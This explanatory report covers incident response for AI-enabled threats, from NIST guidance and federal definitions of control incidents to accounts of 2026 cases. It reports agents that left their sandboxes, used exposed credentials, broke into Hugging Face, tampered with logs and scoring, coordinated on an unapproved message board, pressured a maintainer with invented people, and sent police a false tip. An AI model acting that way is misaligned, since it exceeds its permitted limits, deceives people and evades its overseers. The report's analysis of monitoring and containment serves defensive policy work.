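# Incident response planning for AI-enabled threats: what existing plans cover and what has not been put into practice

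## What counts as an AI incident, and what does a response involve?

Incident response means detecting and containing a harmful event, repairing the damage and learning from it. Large companies and government agencies have done this for decades with computer problems such as stolen passwords, ransomware and server failures. AI incidents are newer and more varied. An attacker may break into an AI system, a person may use one to hurt somebody else, or a system may cause harm that nobody intended. Unintended harm became hard to ignore in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies disclosed that their models had escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*).

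American officials have drawn their AI guidance, and most of its vocabulary, from earlier computer security practice.

### The response cycle in computer security

The usual American reference is Special Publication 800-61, a guide from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that writes technical standards. Revision 2, which NIST published in 2012, divides the work into four phases:

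1. Preparation. The organisation trains a team, gathers its tools (contact lists, forensic workstations, clean copies of operating systems) and secures its systems so that fewer incidents happen at all.
2. Detection and analysis. The team works out from logs and alerts whether something has happened and how bad it is. An organisation may see millions of possible signs a day, so software has to do the first sift.
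3. Containment, eradication and recovery. The team stops the spread, removes the cause and restores service.
4. Post-incident activity. The organisation writes up the cause, the cost and what it should change.

The order is loose. A team cleaning malware off one machine often goes back to detection to see whether other machines have it.

Revision 3, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), replaced this cycle in April 2025. The 2012 model suited a time when incidents were fairly rare, narrow in scope and over within a day or two, so a separate team could deal with each one and collect the lessons afterwards. Incidents are now frequent and recovery can take weeks or months, so lessons collected only after recovery come late.

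Revision 3 therefore spreads the work over the six functions of the Cybersecurity Framework, NIST's general scheme for managing security risk. Govern, Identify and Protect replace the old preparation phase and cover the ongoing work of setting policy, identifying risks and putting safeguards in place. Detect, Respond and Recover cover the incident response itself. Post-incident activity, previously the last phase, is now a standing category called Improvement, which takes in lessons from every function at any time.

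Nelson and colleagues left most of the how-to out of Revision 3, reasoning that the details change too often and differ too much between organisations for one static publication. Revision 2 is detailed enough to include a packing list for the responder's kit bag, while Revision 3 ranks outcomes by priority and leaves the steps to each organisation. That is tolerable for ransomware, because security firms worked out the steps long ago, but AI failures have no comparable body of established practice. In-Q-Tel (2026), a non-profit investor that serves US intelligence agencies and runs rehearsals of AI failures, judges that few organisations are prepared to respond to one, though it gives no count.

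### AI as the target and AI as the cause

Revision 3 takes its definition of a cybersecurity incident from federal law. An incident is roughly an event that endangers, without lawful authority, the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or an information system, or that breaks the law or a security policy. Confidentiality means that outsiders cannot read the information, integrity means that nobody has tampered with it, and availability means that people can get it when they need it. The definition clearly covers the theft of an AI model, but it does not cover a chatbot that talks a user into self-harm, because no information or system has been compromised.

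NIST had to deal with both because the White House, in its AI Action Plan, had told it to include AI in incident response standards. At a NIST workshop in May 2026, Raunak and Cihon proposed two working categories in *AI Incident Management* (2026).

"AI under attack" covers the compromise of an AI system's security properties. Examples include theft of a model, poisoning of its training data, attacks on the cloud servers that run it, and prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text for a model to read and follow as an instruction. "AI-induced incidents" are those in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system caused harm in some other way. They include both misuse and malfunction. Misuse is deliberate, as when a criminal uses a model to help make a bioweapon or a state runs hacking operations through many accounts with one provider. Malfunction includes false statements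 that a model presents as fact, encouragement of a user's delusions, and reward hacking, in which a model earns its score in a way its designers did not want. Raunak and Cihon suggested that NIST might count only harms to national security and public safety.

The categories overlap. In *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, McGregor (2026) drew on eight years of running a public database of AI incidents and told the same workshop to keep security, misuse and accidents separate. But he also observed that misuse becomes a security matter when a provider has set guardrails. If the provider of a hosted model has forbidden a kind of request and somebody gets an answer anyway, the provider has a security incident. So when a hacking group tricks a chatbot into writing attack code, the incident belongs in both of NIST's categories. If the group uses a downloaded model without guardrails instead, the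 incident counts only as misuse, and no provider can cut off the group's access.

In *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Alex Nelson, the lead author of revision 3, separated AI as victim from AI as deceiver (for example, writing better phishing emails) and AI as force-multiplier (running a whole attack campaign). AI-assisted phishing falls outside the working definition of an AI cybersecurity incident because the attacker uses the AI rather than compromising it. Nelson left open whether victims of such attacks would need new guidance, and if so, what.

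The November bulletin on NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which more than 400 people attended, still covers both attacks on AI systems and misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. It lists updating SP 800-61, the standard guide, as future work, so there is no AI edition yet.

### Control incidents and near-misses

By October the federal government needed a narrower term for what had happened in the test environments. The term appears in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), a set of ten voluntary practices from NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The US government now prefers the phrase "super intelligence", or SI, to "AI". The practices concern agents, which are AI systems that take actions toward a goal, such as running commands or sending messages,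 with little supervision.

The agencies define an SI control incident as an occurrence in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the policies, controls or security measures that the operator uses to set the task's limits or maintain human oversight. The limits may be explicit or implicit. The definition does not require harm, so an agent that breaks out of its sandbox, the sealed-off environment for a test, can qualify even if it doesn't affect anyone else's systems. In May, by contrast, NIST's category for malfunctions did require harm. The NSA (2026) press release announcing the practices used a looser description, of actions "with real-world impacts" outside the user's intent, so a developer who relied on it would miss some cases that the definition covers.

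A near-miss is an event that did not become a control incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming one. For example, an agent tries to reach a forbidden server and a network filter stops it. The agencies want developers to look for near-misses because they expose gaps in the controls.

An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor any adversarial source directed it. If an agent steals data because of a prompt injection or a backdoor deliberately built into the model (a hidden behaviour that a chosen signal sets off), the agencies count the action as instructed and do not treat it as the primary cause of a control incident. They distinguish cybersecurity incidents, in which a system is the target, from control incidents, in which the AI system is the source. When an attacker's instructions caused the action, the attacker is the source, and the older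 guidance to lock the intruder out and close the channel applies. If nobody told the agent to act, there is no intruder to lock out, because the fault lies in the model, the task or the limits, and every other copy of that model may have the same fault.

NIST, NSA and CISA add that the two kinds of incident can overlap, since an agent acting outside its limits may break into another company's computers. A control incident can also involve no hacking at all. For example, an agent might make payments nobody authorised, write to outsiders or move physical machinery.

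The exclusion is clearly defined but much harder to apply at the start of an incident, because a log of an agent copying a database can look the same whether or not a hidden line on a web page prompted it. A backdoor is even harder to trace, since someone may have planted it months earlier, during training. Responders will often learn the cause late, so they need to start containment before they know it.

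### Sharing, reporting and responding

A report does little by itself, which is easy to miss because people use "reporting" and "response" almost interchangeably. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) is about the difference between the two. The Forum is an industry body whose members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

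Information sharing is the continuing exchange of safety knowledge among developers, researchers and governments, generally before anything has gone wrong. It depends on trust, and participants stop sharing when they fear being penalized for what they share. Incident reporting is a formal, one-way notice to an authority that a qualifying event has happened, and is usually required by law. Incident response is the work of containing, mitigating and recovering from an incident in real time. The affected developer's technical, legal and security staff lead it, and forensic consultants or government agencies join in serious cases.

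The Frontier Model Forum warns that an authority may be able to receive reports without having the capacity to act on them. It also wants near-misses to be shared voluntarily rather than included in mandatory reports, arguing that broad reporting triggers make serious cases harder to spot and companies less candid. The Forum's members would have to file those reports, so a narrow duty suits them. The Forum is still right that companies will guess at the cause if they have to report it before they finish investigating.

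### What AI changes

Much of the October guidance is ordinary security advice, such as giving each system the least access it needs, keeping a clean baseline to restore from, and holding drills. It differs from ordinary security advice in four ways.

An AI agent may act differently when given the same task twice, so a responder who replays an incident in a safe copy of the system may see nothing wrong even if the model was at fault. Records of what the agent read, wrote and ran during the incident therefore matter more than they would with a conventional program.

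Causes can take weeks to find. An engineer can often trace a software bug to a line of code, but a model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers that nobody can read directly, so investigators have to work backwards from transcripts. Incidents may also go unnoticed. According to Johnson, many researchers at the companies thought it possible that hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes had occurred over the summer. Chris Painter, president of the evaluation group METR, told Congress in October that developers had come to rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor models under test because there was so much data.

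A company can cancel a stolen password or restore a disk from backup, but nobody can revoke a copy of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has the weights file can run the model for as long as they like without the developer's safeguards. NIST, NSA and CISA therefore tell developers to pay particular attention to channels through which an agent could copy weights or run a model unmonitored. Once a copy leaves the developer's systems, the developer can still improve its defences but can no longer contain the model. The same is true of weights that a developer published on purpose.

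The system also acts by itself. Unlike ordinary malware, which does what its author wrote, an agent that is blocked can look for another route, so a responder who stops one process may not have stopped the activity. The agencies advise developers to design controls that assume agents will frequently find and exploit weak points, and to search for places where an agent could persist after a shutdown or pass messages to other agents.

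### One event, four classifications

Suppose a developer is testing an agent on a copy of an airline's booking software, and the agent tries to connect to the server of a parts supplier unrelated to the test and copy its customer file. Who should respond depends on what investigators find. The last column is an inference from the definitions, none of which assigns responders by name.

| Finding | NIST's May category | Control incident? | Who has to act |
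|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody told the agent to leave the test; it was after data that would raise its score | AI-induced (malfunction) | Yes | The developer's model and security teams, who stop every run of that model; the supplier |
| A web page held a hidden instruction, and the agent followed it | AI under attack | No | The developer's security team, which closes the channel and looks for the attacker; the supplier |
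| A user with access talked the agent past its safeguards | AI-induced (misuse), and on McGregor's view a security incident too | No | The developer's abuse team, which suspends the account; the police; the supplier |
| The agent tried, uninstructed, and a network filter blocked it | None, as no harm followed | Near-miss | The developer alone |

If the file was copied out, the supplier has an ordinary cybersecurity incident and can follow SP 800-61 as written. The developer's position is more delicate because its staff could mistake a control incident for a prompt injection. They would then block the web page and restart the agent, which might do the same thing another way.

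The Forum's distinction between responding, reporting and sharing is independent of the categories in the table. The developer is responding when it stops the runs and phones the supplier, and only these actions help the supplier on Sunday. Notifying a regulator on Tuesday is reporting, and discussing with rival developers how the agent got out is sharing.

### Telling a plan from a usable procedure

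In revision 2, NIST separated three kinds of document. A policy defines what counts as an incident and who holds authority. A plan is a roadmap for building the capability. Procedures are the steps, checklists and forms, and NIST wanted organisations to test them for accuracy before giving them to the team. Nelson and colleagues kept the distinction, and their list of what a policy contains includes which roles may disconnect or shut down equipment. Many organisations put their procedures into playbooks, each with written steps for one kind of incident.

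A good deal of what governments and developers have published on AI incidents carries the name of a plan or framework. Five questions show whether anyone could act on it:

- What triggers it? There has to be an observable event or a severity score, so that two people on duty would agree that it had happened.
- Who decides? The document should name a role with the authority to stop a valuable system, and a deputy for when that person is asleep.
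- What do they do? Saul (2026), who runs the incident response team for Amazon Web Services' customers, recommends drawing up a containment decision tree in advance: what the team can isolate without breaking the live service, and what doing nothing would cost.
- By when? An agent can do a great deal in an hour, so "promptly" is not an answer.
- Has anyone tested it? A tabletop exercise, in which the participants talk through an invented incident, is the cheap version. A live drill also shows whether the off switch works.

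"The company will take swift action to contain any AI incident" fails all five tests. A version that passes might read: "When the network filter logs an agent's attempt to reach an address that isn't on the approved list, the engineer on call stops every run of that model within ten minutes, without asking permission, and then calls the head of security, the only person who may restart them. The team last rehearsed this in March, on a weekend night."

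## What happened in the AI incidents of 2026, and how fast did anyone respond?

OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, have all published accounts of 2026 incidents that are detailed enough to show how long the response took. In each case, the agents were under test or in internal use, and they acted on other people's systems. They got past their limits by exploiting software flaws, using login details that strangers had left exposed online, and looking for another route whenever one failed. It took between three days and several months for someone to recognise the problem, and then usually hours to stop it.

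### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block such work to measure the models' full capabilities. It ran the agents in sandboxes meant to keep them off the open internet.

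In its technical report that August, OpenAI dates the start of the incident to 8 July, when agents gained internet access. The agents guessed that Hugging Face might have the test answers. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran code on 41 of the production workers behind Hugging Face's dataset service and downloaded four private code repositories. An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol did some.

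Three outside investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices working out what the agents had done and why. They published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which one of them, Greenblatt (2026) of the safety group Redwood Research, summarised in a post under the same title. About 1,200 agents, each in its own sandbox, had been exchanging notes on a message board that nobody at OpenAI had approved. Within four hours they had a cheat that worked across ExploitGym. They then spent days trying to make the scoring software accept such cheats, and also tried to tamper with logs. METR found that about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

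OpenAI's staff had already seen signs of trouble three times:

- Around 26 May an internal team noticed an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet when they shouldn't have.
- On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using an internal software server as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.
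- On 5 July, after the agents' traffic had knocked that server over, responders found that somebody had taken administrator control of it. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt it. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July, and by six minutes past midnight UTC on 8 July agents were on the internet again.

Detection worked in that an alert reached a person, but escalation failed. OpenAI wrote that in early July the leaders responsible for detection and response did not know about the message board or see why it mattered, although their responders had identified it a week earlier. Nobody on duty in June seems to have had a rule that called for a stop when agents passed notes between sandboxes.

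The rest of the timeline is short:

- 16 July: Hugging Face announces a security incident.
- 17 July: OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the incident has affected OpenAI's data.
- 19 July, 12:03 UTC: a monitoring tool flags unusual account activity on OpenAI's research systems.
- 19 July, 17:37 UTC: responders begin stopping the ExploitGym runs.
- 20 July: responders find Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and call Hugging Face. The two companies compare evidence and realise that they are probably investigating the same incident.
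- 21 July: OpenAI discloses its part publicly.
- 23 July: OpenAI has shut down every workload it knows of that uses that family of research models, and has locked down the weights. On 29 July it finds one more version running and shuts that down too.

Five and a half hours passed between the alert and the first attempt to stop the runs. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets from OpenAI's cloud systems, took control of an underlying machine and created an administrator account. At 17:34, one of them solved the challenge it had been set, three minutes before responders started trying to stop the runs.

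The alert of 19 July came from separate activity against OpenAI's own infrastructure, six days after the Hugging Face break-in had ended. If the agents had stopped when the break-in ended on 13 July, OpenAI might have learned of its role only from Hugging Face. Hugging Face's investigation had found the address of OpenAI's internal server, but the companies didn't work out the connection until they spoke on 20 July.

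### The UK AI Security Institute's test

A few days later AISI had its own incident while comparing two simulated networks on which agents practise hacking. It ran seven models on them a total of 122 times. The agents did not have to escape to reach the internet, because AISI had deliberately given them access so that they could download tools. It had also switched off the developers' cyber filters.

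According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of the runs went beyond the test and acted against real people and organisations, in 19 distinct ways. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the 19 and GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two. In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project, then invented several people to pressure the maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but acknowledged that in several cases human vigilance had only narrowly prevented it.

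The activity ran from 25 to 28 July. On the morning of the 28th, AISI's security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test machine, and within minutes the team running the evaluation was reading the agent's logs. The team found the malicious code submission, declared a security incident, stopped all related evaluations and cut internal access to the most capable models. Within an hour of the alert, it had ended every run and isolated the machines.

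That is the fastest containment in any of these accounts. AISI had an easier job than OpenAI, because it could see which test was responsible and the agents had not spread into AISI's other systems. It also stopped everything before it understood the cause.

Before publishing on 4 August, AISI notified GitHub, which hosts the project, and worked with it to remove what the agent had left behind and warn the users the agent had approached. AISI also contacted other affected parties, but gave no dates for any of these notices.

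AISI replayed the scenario and reported in October that telling Mythos 5 the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks, even though the model often said, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful. This result suggests that clarifying the prompt may not be enough to fix a case like this. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), published alongside AISI's findings, called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

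### What Anthropic found in its transcripts

Anthropic staff, by contrast, found the company's cases by searching old transcripts, the logs of what a model read, wrote and did. No alarm had gone off.

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems in three cybersecurity evaluations, the earliest of them in April. An evaluation partner had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. The search behind that disclosure covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed some. In August, while gathering material to share with METR, staff found a fourth case from January, seven months after it happened.

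Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated first pass flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude then reviewed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reported that the search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. This result depends on how well one Claude model recognises misconduct by another. The company had notified all the affected parties.

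Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, described less severe cases, in which models ran commands on other people's servers, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, accessed data that required a fee or an access token, and evaded limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Some of the sites belonged to federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic withheld the names of the organisations, partly at their request, but more details of two cases soon became public.

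In one incident on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide, the Associated Press reported in Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The model's task was to make up and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a police page about the homicide, it filled in the form and claimed to have seen someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not prohibited filling in forms. The tip went to spam and no detective worked on it. Anthropic detected the tip in late September and told the police in early October.

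In the other incident, models submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's public website after practice environments failed to load, according to *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026). *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (EconoTimes, 2026) dates one application to May and the other 19 to August, and reports that the department had processed none of them by the time reviewers found the activity. If anyone had caught the first application in May, Anthropic would have had about two months to fix the practice environment before the other 19 were submitted.

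### The response times side by side

The dates in the table come from the organisations' own accounts where those include dates, and from police statements and press reports for the two Anthropic cases.

| Stage | OpenAI and Hugging Face | AISI's test | Philadelphia tip | Visa applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 8 July (online); 11 July (inside Hugging Face) | 25 July | 18 July | May (1) and August (19) |
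| Detection | 19 July | 28 July | Late September | By early October; exact date not public |
| Containment | Began 19 July, 5.5 hours after the alert; last model version shut down 29 July | 28 July, within an hour of the alert | Single action; live internet access off by 9 October | Live internet access off by 9 October |
| Notice to affected party | 20 July | Before 4 August; exact date not public | Early October | Early October |
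| Notice to government | None in OpenAI's account of its response | AISI is itself a government body | Early October | Early October |
| Public disclosure | 21 July | 4 August | 9 October | 9 October |
| Start to detection | 8 days after entry to Hugging Face | 3 days | About 10 weeks | 4 to 5 months for the first |

The times in the OpenAI column depend heavily on which event counts as the start. On 26 May, agents in another research workload used exposed credentials to write to Hugging Face. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected with the July break-in and does not count it as part of the incident. Counting it would lengthen the gap before the July alert from eight days to nearly eight weeks.

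OpenAI and AISI told the public within about a week of understanding what was happening. Anthropic's October cases took longer, mainly because nobody was looking. Security tools are built to detect the odd network traffic that a break-in generates, but a model filling in a web form looks like any other visitor.

In three of the four columns, a person or system on the receiving end limited the damage before the organisation running the agents noticed anything. Hugging Face found the intruder itself and had changed two of the stolen credentials before OpenAI called. Someone publicly challenged the open-source project's code while AISI's agent was still working, and a spam filter caught the murder tip. None of the three targets had any warning, and a smaller target might not have had a security team or a suspicious maintainer.

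The October federal guidance counts breaches of implicit limits as control incidents, and these cases show why it has to. AISI had not told its agents to leave strangers alone because it assumed that models with safety training wouldn't need to be told. Anthropic's instructions to Haiku did not cover the tip it sent. On a strict reading, neither model broke a written rule, but it would be odd to say that nothing went wrong. Implicit limits are difficult for responders because an automated monitor can check a list of forbidden addresses far more easily than it can check common sense.

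### Complaints about delay, and the replies

The Philadelphia police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable" and pointed out that such cases involve real victims and grieving families. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) also reported criticism of the company for taking two months. Anthropic said the October cases had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less serious than the intrusions it had reported in July and September. It also said it had briefed the White House and notified each agency involved.

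One tip in a spam folder did little harm, but the police can still be right to complain that the outcome depended on luck for ten weeks. Anthropic could not have known in July that the harm would be small, because it didn't know about the tip. Most of the ten weeks passed before Anthropic found it. Anthropic then took perhaps a week or two to tell the police, which is slow for a phone call but is a separate problem from the late detection.

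In response to the disclosure, the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force President Trump had created days earlier, demanded that AI companies disclose unauthorised agent behaviour immediately and cooperate with law enforcement. Cross quotes it as calling this "not optional". IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) describes the directive as an order for the companies to secure their systems. Immediate disclosure is hard for a company that finds its incidents by searching old logs, because it can't report an incident until it discovers it.

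The complaint about OpenAI was that it gave too little detail. Hugging Face had published a 23-page report by 29 July, while OpenAI added seven bullet points to its original post and promised more "in the coming weeks". Fortune (2026) reported that security researchers and executives were pressing the company hard to share what it had learned. OpenAI said it first needed to finish a thorough internal review, and it published its full report on 26 August. Forlini (2026) wrote in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI still hadn't disclosed everything.

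Five weeks is a defensible time for an investigation that had to reconstruct the work of hundreds of agents, but a long wait for other developers who may be running similar tests. A short technical warning in the first days, covering only the flaws and the missed signs, would have served them better than a complete account in late August. OpenAI did part of this by reporting the flaws to the maker of the affected software and speaking at the Black Hat security conference.

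METR called for outside researchers to investigate root causes, including whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would address it. According to The Decoder, METR estimated that a full inquiry could take weeks or months, and suggested that narrower first investigations could give the public basic facts sooner. The August investigation shows the limits of a narrow inquiry. OpenAI restricted it to 7 to 13 July, so it began after the June alert and the July server compromise and ended before the activity of 19 July. Only OpenAI has publicly explained why on-call staff let the June run continue.

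That decision may matter in court. The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. In its report, which predates the suit, OpenAI stresses that the agents used previously unknown flaws and coordinated in ways that nobody expected. Those points are fair for May but much weaker for 8 July, by which time staff had seen agents coordinate, get online without permission and take over a server. OpenAI conceded that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

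### What each organisation changed

OpenAI has extended automated monitoring of models' written reasoning and actions, aiming to notify staff within 30 minutes of worrying activity. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the teams on call cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This default is the company's most useful change, since the run in June continued because nobody had shown that it needed to stop.

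OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but it tested this after the incident, when it already knew the details. An alert reached a person on 27 June and changed nothing, so the rule about pausing probably matters more than the earlier page.

As of the August report, OpenAI was still building tools to halt evaluations across the whole company and to end them automatically if nobody answers a page. It was also adding a protocol for misaligned behaviour to its existing AI Safety Incident Response Plan. The protocol will set severity levels and specify who may pause activity, isolate systems and approve a restart. It will also cover notices to affected parties "where appropriate", with no time limit. In July, then, OpenAI had a response plan, but its staff lacked clear answers about what would trigger it and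 who would make decisions in this kind of event.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier, a small monitoring model, that watches for agents trying to break out of a test or unexpectedly getting online. It blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. That would suit the January and April intrusions, but it looks less suited to the murder tip, because Haiku had permission to be on the web and wasn't trying to escape. After the October findings, the company went further and switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. This measure is crude and makes the tests less realistic, but it works immediately.

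AISI now requires staff to justify internet access for each evaluation, which was previously standard in cyber tests. It is adding finer network controls and monitoring that can block an action during a test, because the 28 July alert came from general security tools after the fact. It is also checking that tasks are solvable. In some of the July runs, a faulty prompt made the task look impossible to complete within the rules. OpenAI's agents had similarly started looking for ways to get online in May, after a training run gave one of them a task that it could not complete offline.

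## What has the US government planned since 2024, and what has it delivered?

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the US government had been preparing for AI security incidents for two years. It had held two rehearsals, published a voluntary guide to sharing information and given its agencies a list of further tasks. It has published much more guidance since then. There is much less evidence that it has delivered the practical items on the list, such as equipment for response teams and a centre for passing on warnings.

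Two agencies, NIST and CISA, have done most of the federal work on incident response for AI-enabled threats. NIST writes standards and does not send staff to incidents. CISA, part of the Department of Homeland Security, helps victims, protects the networks of civilian federal agencies, and assists the operators of critical infrastructure such as power grids, banks and hospitals.

### Two rehearsals

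In June 2024 CISA held a four-hour tabletop exercise in which more than 50 people from government and industry talked through an invented cyberattack on a system that used AI. It held a second in September, set in the financial sector. CISA ran both through the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), its standing partnership with technology companies, other agencies and foreign governments. CISA says that Microsoft and Scale AI, a company that prepares training data for AI models, hosted the exercises and that about 150 AI specialists took part across the two.

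According to CISA's web page *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, the agency wanted to find out what information companies and government could usefully share, how companies would handle a multistage attack, and where existing plans fell short. In September, the participants, including critical infrastructure operators that were adding AI to their own systems, also tested a draft playbook.

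A few hours of discussion can show whether people know whom to call, which mattered in July 2026, when OpenAI and Hugging Face spent several days investigating the same break-in before they compared evidence. But CISA's stated aims all concern cyber incidents involving an AI-enabled system, and none mentions a developer whose own agent is the intruder. A company that had rehearsed only outside attacks would have had little practice at considering whether the attacker was one of its own test runs.

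### The collaboration playbook

The exercises led to the *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, which CISA published on 14 January 2025, six days before the change of administration. It is for companies that supply, build or use AI systems, and it covers two situations.

The first is routine sharing, in which CISA invites partners to pass on suspicious activity and attack methods they have noticed, even if nobody has been harmed. The second is a specific incident or a newly found vulnerability (a flaw that an attacker could exploit). For these, CISA supplies a checklist covering what happened, when and how somebody noticed, which AI system was involved, what technical traces the attacker left and how the company has responded. The traces are the most useful part for other companies, which can search their own logs for the same network addresses or malicious inputs.

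Partners send this information to the JCDC directly or through CISA's general channels for reporting incidents and vulnerabilities. They can mark how widely it may be shared using the Traffic Light Protocol, a colour code that security teams use worldwide. Red restricts it to the people in the conversation, and "clear" lets anyone share it.

CISA staff then check the report and compare it with others. They may warn other likely victims, publish an advisory, or work with companies to disrupt the attacker's servers. The playbook does not commit CISA to any of these steps. CISA described it as explaining the actions it "may take", so a company that reports an attack has no assurance of a prompt reply.

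Sharing is voluntary, and companies worry about what happens to the information they share. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 addresses much of that worry by protecting companies from lawsuits over threat information they share in the approved way and exempting that information from public records requests. Congress let the law lapse for about six weeks in the autumn of 2025, and it was close to expiring again in November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), which relays reporting by Reuters. Companies could still send reports without the law, but their lawyers would have more reason to object.

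The playbook also covers only cybersecurity. NIST took its working definition of "AI under attack" from the playbook. The definition applies the usual test of confidentiality, integrity and availability to AI systems and to other systems that they enable or create. It clearly covers the theft of model weights, but not the false murder tip that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent to Philadelphia police, because nobody had compromised Haiku and the police web form was working normally.

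The playbook only partly fits the Hugging Face break-in. Hugging Face could report the intrusion to CISA like any other victim. OpenAI had the information that Hugging Face needed, but its part in the incident began when its own agents left a test, and a playbook for sharing information about attacks on AI offers little help with that. OpenAI's published account of its response doesn't mention notifying the government, although the playbook had been available for 18 months by then. OpenAI may have told officials privately.

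Of the five questions for a usable procedure, the playbook does best on testing, because CISA tried a draft on some of its intended users. Its checklist also sets out actual steps. But the playbook sets no deadline, and each company decides who makes the decision and whether an event is worth reporting. That is reasonable for a guide to information sharing, and is a problem only if someone treats the playbook as a plan for containing an incident.

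CISA's director at the time, Jen Easterly, promised regular updates. The events of 2026 give the agency plenty of material for one.

### The tasks in the AI Action Plan

The Trump administration published its AI Action Plan in July 2025. Most of it concerns building data centres, speeding up research and selling American technology abroad, but a short passage covers what to do when AI fails. The passage, whose reasoning Raunak and Cihon quoted at NIST's May workshop, calls for the government to plan ahead so that a failure does little damage to critical services, and to add AI to the incident response methods that agencies and companies already use. It does not call for a new emergency service for AI.

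Counting two neighbouring passages on critical infrastructure, the plan has six tasks that bear on incident response:

- NIST should work with industry to bring AI into the standards, response frameworks, best practices and technical capabilities of incident response teams. The plan's example of a capability is the "fly-away kit", the equipment that a team can carry to a site.
- The government should revise the playbooks that CISA writes for federal agencies, so that they take account of AI systems.
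- The revised playbooks should require each agency's chief information security officer to consult its chief AI officer, its senior privacy official and NIST's AI centre.
- The defence, homeland security and intelligence departments should encourage the sharing of information about vulnerabilities in AI.
- Homeland Security should maintain guidance for private companies on responding to threats specific to AI.
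- Homeland Security should set up an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, or AI-ISAC, to pass threat information between infrastructure sectors.

Only the fourth has a deadline, and only indirectly. The White House linked it to a June 2025 executive order that gave the departments until 1 November 2025 to include AI vulnerabilities in their incident tracking and response.

In November 2025, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank that works on defence and technology, published *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* by Egan, Michaels and Withers. The report welcomed the plan as a foundation but called it "a high-level blueprint". It found open questions about how agencies would carry out the plan and under what legal authority, and argued that many of the tasks still needed money and detailed rules.

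Reviews of the plan's first year contain little about these six tasks. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) audited all 103 of the plan's recommendations up to 27 August 2026. It found that the administration had completed a public output for seven and partly carried out 54, while nine were in progress and outsiders could not verify 33. It doesn't give separate results for incident response. GovCIO's *One Year Later*, a news article on the plan's most significant programmes, lists a scientific research mission, AI platforms for civil servants and soldiers, an export scheme and faster permits for data centres. None of these concerns incident response, but a list of highlights would probably omit a revised playbook even if one existed.

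The Wilson Center also noticed that departments made the most progress on recommendations they could satisfy by publishing something, and the least on those that depended on money, construction or sustained work between agencies. This pattern applies to incident response, which needs both kinds of work. An agency can publish guidance on its own, but a working team needs people, equipment and practice with the companies it would help.

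### NIST's work on standards

NIST has done the most visible work on its task. On 14 May 2026, ten months after the plan appeared, it held a one-day workshop at its campus in Gaithersburg, Maryland, to present a roadmap, learn which playbooks and frameworks people were already using, and find gaps in existing guidance.

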